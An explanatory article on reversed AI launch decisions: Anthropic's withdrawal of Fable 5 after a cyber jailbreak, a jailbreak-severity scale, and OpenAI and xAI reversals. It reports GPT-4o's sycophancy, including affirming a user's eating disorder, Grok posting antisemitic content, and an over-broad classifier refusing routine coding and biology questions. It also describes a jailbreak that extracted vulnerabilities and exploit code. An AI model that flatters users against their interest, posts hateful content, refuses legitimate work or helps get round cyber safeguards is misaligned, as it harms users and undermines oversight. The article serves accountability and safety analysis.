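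Anthropic had built more than one version of the limits, measured their side effects and revised the design, so they were not a last-minute addition. In the section heading, Anthropic calls them "competitive use safeguards", which slightly supports Lambert's suspicion about its motives, though the phrase may refer only to the ban on building competing models.

The other corrections of 11 June were mostly slips, such as figures that named Mythos instead of Fable. The 25 June correction to the alignment-risk rating changed only the summary. The detailed assessment in Section 2.4 already had "very low", and Anthropic used the same rating for Fable 5 in its system card for Opus 5 in July. Also on 25 June, Anthropic admitted that it had described a change to one benchmark's grading that was not yet in place when it ran the published tests. None of these slips affected a launch decision, but they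 suggest that nobody had checked the summary closely against the body of the card.

### The data-retention rule

On the same day, Anthropic announced another unpopular rule, this time openly, that it would keep all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through, and an espionage campaign may look harmless one request at a time. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system has flagged them, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

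Consumer accounts already had a retention period, so the rule affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores nothing. Forrester objected in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the rule overrode those agreements for any traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out. Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier hold their data for any reason.

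Anthropic changed the rule after 84 days. On 1 September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that the company had designed with more than 100 customers. Businesses can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and their own staff review whatever Anthropic's automated systems flag. Competition may have contributed to the change. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' data the month before.

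That headline overstates the change. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explains that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they control where. After Fable 5.2 launched in November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum retention period. Eligible customers could use zero retention for a limited time while Anthropic phased in the new system.

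Customers still objected to the retention rule, but Anthropic's openness about it changed what they objected to. They knew the terms before they sent a prompt. They could keep using older models under their existing agreements and negotiate over who held the data. Users could not negotiate over the hidden limits in this way, because nobody could tell when the limits applied. The comparison is imperfect, since large companies with contracts have more leverage than researchers on social media, and the researchers got their change far sooner. Even so, the retention rule did not lead customers to suspect the model's answers.

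### Who approved the hidden limits?

Anthropic has not publicly named the person who approved the hidden limits. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who signs off on deployments, presumably approved the launch with the limits in place. It is unknown whether the officer considered the secrecy separately or whether anyone argued against it.

There is also no public evidence that Anthropic consulted anyone outside the company about hiding the limits. In the system card, Anthropic credits no outside tester with reviewing this decision, and the only consultation it describes is with its own models. Lambert and others objected so quickly that a few short conversations with researchers like him would probably have exposed the problem.

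In its apology, Anthropic attributed the mistake to a wrong trade-off between speed and visibility, but did not say who made the trade-off or what the company would do differently next time. Thezvi gave the quick reversal top marks and the explanation a B-minus, and wanted Anthropic to take more responsibility for how the error happened.

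## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn three days after launch?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on Friday 12 June 2026 because the US Department of Commerce had barred foreign nationals from using it, and the company could not tell which of its users were foreign. Officials acted after researchers at Amazon got past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do everything the researchers had shown, but it added a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. The order came a day after Anthropic corrected its system card about the hidden limits on AI research, but it arose from a separate dispute.

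Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The government's case has reached the public mainly through posts by David Sacks, a White House adviser, and remarks by unnamed officials. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, said only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

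Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5 just after its launch, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of every leading lab's models worried him. Amazon may have been responding to a government request, since a Politico source cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) said the government had asked it for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

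The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and would not describe the threat. Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. According to Nolan's summary of Politico's reporting, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. It is unclear how much warning Anthropic had, but by both sides' accounts the company disputed the severity of the finding and kept the model running.

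The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as exporting the model, so the order also covered non-citizens working in America, including Anthropic employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute and recorded the cut-off at 9:59 p.m.

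The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

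### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the danger comes from what the underlying model can do. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

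Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had obtained with it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

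If those tests are sound, the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. But the tests don't show what the same technique could have got Fable 5 to do on harder targets, which may be what the government feared. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post gives results only for the tasks in the report. Anthropic's account also became less flattering over time. On 12 June it described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

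Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had got the kind of help defenders routinely need, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Her judgement carries weight because she saw the evidence, although she got it from Anthropic.

In July, FAR.AI ran a wider test, reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It tried 1,500 attacks on each of four models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. It found 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks used publicly documented techniques, and the results came out four weeks after Fable 5 returned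 with stronger safeguards, so they don't show that the June version was secure or rule out a narrow bypass like Amazon's. Still, officials stopped a model whose safeguards were probably among the strongest available and left Gemini 3.1 Pro on sale, which makes sense only if a narrow bypass in a very capable model is worse than a universal jailbreak in a less capable one.

### The safety margin

Part of the disagreement came from how Anthropic had set its classifiers. A classifier that blocks only clearly harmful requests will miss some harmful ones that are disguised or ambiguous. Anthropic therefore also blocks requests that are probably harmless but don't look clearly safe, a band it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

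The margin makes it unclear what a jailbreak has achieved. Someone who gets a blocked request answered has bypassed the safeguard, but the answer may be one that Anthropic would have preferred to allow and that a smaller margin would not have blocked. Anthropic puts every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this minor category. It distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them.

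Outsiders had little way of checking that classification in mid-June, because Anthropic didn't publish its detailed list of what its classifiers should block until the relaunch. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the list on 3 July. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, and as high-risk if they can't. Two almost identical requests could therefore belong in different categories, depending on what rival models can do at the time.

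The list also complicates Anthropic's defence. It puts exploit development in the high-risk category, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Yet the company described Amazon's finding, which included exploit code, as routine defensive work. A simple demonstration is far from a working weapon, and Haiku 4.5 could write the same one, which is good evidence that it was harmless. But an official who judged by the type of task could reasonably have reached a different conclusion from an engineer who compared the output with other models'.

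### How Fable 5 came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a letter Lutnick wrote that day crediting the negotiations with "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

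The main technical change was a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that any output that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and it doesn't show whether CAISI considered the original bypass minor. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the decision to withdraw the model.

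The new classifier made the model less useful to legitimate users because it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that the model had become worse at programming and refused basic biology questions. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right about Amazon's report, the fix mostly blocks useful work. It may still have been worth making, because it ended a shutdown that had left those users without the model entirely.

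Anthropic also opened a channel for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised that a team would monitor such channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the programme much more transparent than usual, because researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected developers. However, the programme does not pay researchers and covers only cybersecurity.

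### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed much of the confusion on the lack of a common way to rate a jailbreak's severity. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting one. In the early version, Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four criteria and add up the results:

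- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

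A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise if they think the formula understates the danger but may not lower. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how the baseline for capability gain changes over time. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

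No official score for Amazon's finding is public, but the reported facts allow a rough one.

| Criterion | Reading closest to Anthropic's | Reading closest to the government's |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models matched every result | Above zero, if the technique also works on flaws that only Fable 5 can find |
| Breadth | Low, with several vulnerabilities but one kind of task | Higher, because the model also wrote exploit code |
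| Ease of weaponisation | Irrelevant once capability gain is zero | Possibly high, since Anthropic itself called the jailbreak relatively simple |
| Discoverability | Low, because Amazon reported it privately | High, if a China-linked group already had it |
| Result | CJS-0 | Uncertain, but above CJS-0 |

Almost everything depends on the first row. In a later row, Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was simple even weakens its case, because a simple technique is easier to use. The simplicity is harmless only if the technique gives attackers nothing they don't already have.

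By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released version 1.0 of a similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale scores four components from zero to three: capability gain and scope, which make up severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which make up likelihood. Capability gain again limits the other three scores, and a three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as one without safeguards. The Forum adds that a jailbreak scoring zero can still be harmful, but ordinary security practice should deal with it. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

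### What the government had checked before launch

Anthropic had told the US government about Fable 5's planned launch date several times and the government had not objected, a source close to the company told Axios. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that the British institute made some progress toward one in early testing. Anthropic has not said how many of those hours the US government contributed, or whether the government's testers saw the final safeguards.

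Anthropic had also warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so it had anticipated and accepted the risk of a discovery like Amazon's. Nobody had settled with the government beforehand whether the government accepted that risk too.

The government had only just begun to set up a process for such agreements. On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, agencies had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.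 An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, Lutnick required government approval before any foreigner could use Fable 5. This was consistent with the order's wording, because he relied on export-control law and the order leaves departments' existing legal powers intact. But the effect was close to mandatory licensing or preclearance, and one person familiar with the matter described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". An official said any future model at Mythos level would have to go through the administration.

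The voluntary arrangement has done little to make the rules clearer. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House said it had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished in September. It is reasonable to keep a benchmark of cyberattack skills secret, since publishing it could help attackers or let developers train for it, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify because companies need to know it to plan their launches.

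Anthropic made four commitments to the government when the controls ended:

- It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for independent testing, and take part in the clearinghouse.
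- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The promise of early access matters most because it covers the safeguards as well as the model, and the June dispute was about safeguards. But Anthropic did not say how many days officials would get or promise to wait for their approval, so passing government tests is still not a condition of launch. Anthropic says it would accept such a condition if Congress enacted it and the process were transparent and grounded in technical facts.

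### Would an agreed standard have prevented the shutdown?

With an agreed severity standard, both sides would at least have known what to measure. Officials and Anthropic could have run the tasks in Amazon's report on other public models and compared the results. Anthropic said on the day of the order that GPT-5.5 could match what the report showed. If the government had confirmed this and accepted the standard, the jailbreak would have rated CJS-0 and a recall would have been hard to defend.

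That assumes officials would have accepted the result. Anthropic's draft does not name a neutral scorer, and it allows assessors to raise a score when they think the formula misses something. An official worried about harder targets or Chinese access could have used that discretion to raise the score. The draft also sets no level at which a government should order a model offline. Anthropic promises to begin mitigating the most severe jailbreaks immediately, but that promise binds only Anthropic.

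Distrust had also built up before any scoring took place. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that would get the restricted Mythos model, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. If that account is right, Amazon's report gave the NSA an opportunity to get controls it already wanted, and a low score might only have delayed them.

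A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. This suggests officials cared at least as much about the company's response as about the jailbreak's exact severity. A standard for scoring jailbreaks would probably have worked only alongside a procedure specifying who does the scoring, how long they have, and what the developer does in the meantime. CAISI was an obvious candidate to do the scoring, since it later tested both sets of safeguards. A developer could block a wider range of cyber requests for a few days while the testers worked, which would inconvenience some users but leave the model available to everyone else.

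## Which other launch decisions were reversed within days?

In 2025 OpenAI reversed four decisions within about a week of putting them into effect. It withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and a smaller update to its o4-mini model, brought back an old model it had removed when it launched GPT-5, and promised to replace a copyright rule for its video generator, Sora 2. In the same year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, withdrew instructions under which its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic comments. GPT-5 and Sora 2 were major launches, while the other three changes were updates to products already in use.

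The ChatGPT update reveals the most about how a release works, because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff trained, tested and approved it, though this is the company's account of its own mistake. OpenAI published the post-mortem on 2 May 2025, a week after the launch. Willison (2025) called the company's initial explanation "relatively thin", but compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

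### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, staff try many small changes to the training, often testing them separately, then combine them in a single model and evaluate it for launch.

In training, the model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Staff must also decide how much weight each signal gets.

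In the April 2025 update, OpenAI changed how the model used feedback, recent data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

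An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose an answer correcting the user's mistake scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the correction scores higher. If user approval gets 30% of the weight, the correction scores 0.68 and the flattering answer 0.69. Training then favours flattery, even though the primary signal still has 70% of the weight.

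OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment isolating the effect of the buttons. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so only tests of the combined model could have exposed the problem.

A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them even when this is against their interest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says such models exploit quirks in the people who rate them, so that answers look better without being better. OpenAI found that the updated GPT-4o validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Bloomberg reported an exchange, recounted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger. About 500 million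 people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation.

### Why the launch went ahead

The updated model passed most of OpenAI's checks. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to measure a model's maths, coding, chat performance and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

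The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to score well. OpenAI admitted that the test lacked the signals needed to show sycophancy in enough detail.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Sycophancy can harm users who have no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress, not to stop releases. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on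 the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good measurements against a vague objection. It launched because of the positive signals from trial users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The decision is more understandable without hindsight, since a company that stopped every update that made a tester uneasy would hold back many harmless ones. But OpenAI could also have asked the testers to identify what bothered them and then built a small test for it. The post-mortem discusses only launching or withholding the update.

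None of the signs of weaker governance described earlier fits this launch well. OpenAI does not appear to have skipped a required test, and it has since explained why it overruled the testers. The main problem was that none of the checks required for launch covered sycophancy.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff then watched how people used it and read their feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended.

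Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This was a quick but partial remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that changing a system prompt has a more limited effect than retraining. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because engineers were trying to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

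OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the reversal on 29 April. The 25 April entry had described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes, but gave no indication of a marked change in personality. OpenAI later admitted that its notes contained too little information and that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle.

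### What OpenAI promised to change

In the post-mortem, OpenAI announced six changes to its process:

- It would formally treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- In some cases, it would add an "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model and give direct feedback before launch.
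- It would give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing in the final decision.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would develop better tests of whether a model follows the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

The best evidence that OpenAI followed through is its sycophancy testing. The company had said separately that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and three months later it published results for GPT-5. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

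These are large improvements, though OpenAI measured them itself. It had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the scores used for training resembled those used for evaluation, the offline results may make the model look somewhat better than it is, as the April ratings did. The reduction in real conversations is more reassuring, but OpenAI called that measurement preliminary.

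OpenAI said in May that its release process did not yet cover emotional reliance, and it still had no test for it when it launched a version of ChatGPT's default model on 15 August. OpenAI later tested that model, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports the results. The model stayed within OpenAI's rules 50.7% of the time in difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, and 27.3% of the time when a user might be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. An update on 3 October raised the scores to 97.6% and 92.6%.

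OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models were already handling badly, so the August failure rates are much higher than the rate in ordinary conversations. They do show that the company launched a model with serious weaknesses in an area it had publicly called a gap three months earlier. Some of the delay may have been hard to avoid, since the problem is difficult to define and OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October update. But OpenAI had promised to improve its testing, and it still launched another model without waiting for the missing tests.

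OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about communication. In June 2025, it included known limitations in its announcements of a voice update and the o3-pro model. Its release notes for updates to ChatGPT's everyday "Instant" models in February, March and May 2026 describe improvements but no comparable limitations, though OpenAI may have published those elsewhere.

The model release notes do cover some very small changes. In March 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that it had reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe" in the model's answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers in two settings, and accidentally shortened it in a third. The notes have no entry for that date. OpenAI described the change there only on 4 February, when it corrected the accident after 25 days.

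It is harder to check whether behaviour problems can now block a launch or whether expert testers have more influence. If staff stop an update before release, users may never learn that it existed. The published sycophancy scores show that OpenAI runs the tests, but not what score would make it postpone a model. The release notes through August 2026 do not mention an alpha phase, but OpenAI promised one only "in some cases" and could have run it privately.

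OpenAI also said in its first explanation that users would be able to choose from several default personalities. By January 2026, they could select base styles such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's answers were. Users who want constant agreement may use this control over tone to get more of it.

Monitoring worked better than pre-launch testing in OpenAI's next reversal. On 6 June 2025, the company announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, that it had released less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, so OpenAI found the fault without waiting for a public outcry. The company did not explain what the flags concerned or whether anyone had noticed a problem before release, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the fault was.

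### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was involved in another reversal that August. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and began removing eight older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Users lost the older models as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts, and their existing conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Developers could still use the models through OpenAI's API.

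OpenAI told VentureBeat that people would no longer have to choose a model for each task, because GPT-5 would replace them all. An automatic switch would send each request to a faster version or one that spent longer reasoning. This was a reasonable aim, since many users had found the old menu confusing, but others had built habits around a particular model. On Reddit, people said they relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and emotional nuance, and that GPT-5 was different enough to disrupt what they were doing.

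In a post quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the automatic switch had broken for part of launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the anger was therefore about a temporary failure, but fixing the switch would not have satisfied people who preferred GPT-4o's style.

Altman announced the reversal shortly before noon Pacific time on 8 August, a day after the launch. Plus subscribers regained GPT-4o over the following weekend but had to enable it in settings, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August OpenAI restored it to the model menu by default for all paid users. Free users did not regain access.

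The episode was awkward for OpenAI because there were also reasons to move people off GPT-4o. The week before, the company had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Casey Fiesler, a professor cited by Willison, called the issue ethically complicated. A more careful model might protect vulnerable users, but some of them could be hurt by suddenly losing a model they relied on for advice.

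OpenAI had some reason to expect this reaction. One of the biggest lessons in its May post-mortem was that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, though no specific warning about removing GPT-4o is publicly known. Still, a notice period would have taken little effort compared with retraining a model, and it would have given OpenAI time to learn who still depended on GPT-4o.

When he restored GPT-4o, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave most users 15 days. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to the company. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth (OpenAI, 2026). By the time of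 the announcement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI said it had used those subscribers' feedback to improve the personality of newer models.

Fifteen days' notice is better than none, but it isn't much. In a later announcement, in May 2026, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

### Sora 2's copyright rule

OpenAI released Sora 2 and an accompanying app on 30 September 2025 (Barkin, 2025, *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*). Users could generate short videos from written descriptions and insert themselves or their friends. The copyright dispute concerned characters owned by others.

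OpenAI's original rule required copyright owners to opt out if they did not want their work to appear in Sora 2 videos. Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report, published on the eve of the launch, that OpenAI had begun telling talent agencies and studios about the rule only in the previous week. Sora 2 would not generate recognisable public figures without their consent, so OpenAI already had a stricter rule that it could have applied to fictional characters.

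Users were soon making videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario, some of them offensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* describes one in which SpongeBob gives a speech as a dictator. Talent agencies and studios advised their clients to opt out, and Cartoon Brew reported that legal experts expected lawsuits if the opt-out rule stayed in place.

On Friday 3 October (Free Malaysia Today, *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app*, 2025), Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders more detailed control over how people could use their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the option to forbid any use. He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear.

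Altman announced the change three days after launch, but rights holders had to wait longer for the controls, which he said would come "soon", without giving a date. He warned that some unwanted videos might still get through. He also did not say outright that OpenAI would block every character until its owner gave permission, although the comparison with likenesses suggests something close to that.

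Altman wrote that OpenAI had spent "a lot of time discussing this before launch" but could do more than theorise once people were using the product. He expected some missteps and promised to correct them quickly. Real use can reveal things that discussion cannot, such as how many videos people will make for very small audiences, but a longer consultation would probably have revealed that film studios would object to an opt-out rule. Altman's approach instead put much of the burden of the experiment on the owners of the characters.

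### Grok's instructions

At xAI, the fault was in the instructions given to Grok, which replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. On 6 July 2025, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added several lines to Grok's public system prompt, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. They included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok then made antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

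xAI gave a different explanation for the posts. It traced them to a software change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, which had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. These made Grok more likely to echo posts on X, including extremist ones. The change was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on 8 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then deleted the old code and apologised. In the statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it stressed that the language model itself was not the cause and thanked users of X for identifying the abuse.

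The accident does not fully explain what happened. According to The Decoder, the old instructions also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. xAI had deliberately added a very similar line to the public prompt about 31 hours before the software change. However, the public version required evidence for such claims, and the old code could explain why Grok copied the tone of extremist posts. Both changes may have contributed, but xAI blamed the accidental one in its apology.

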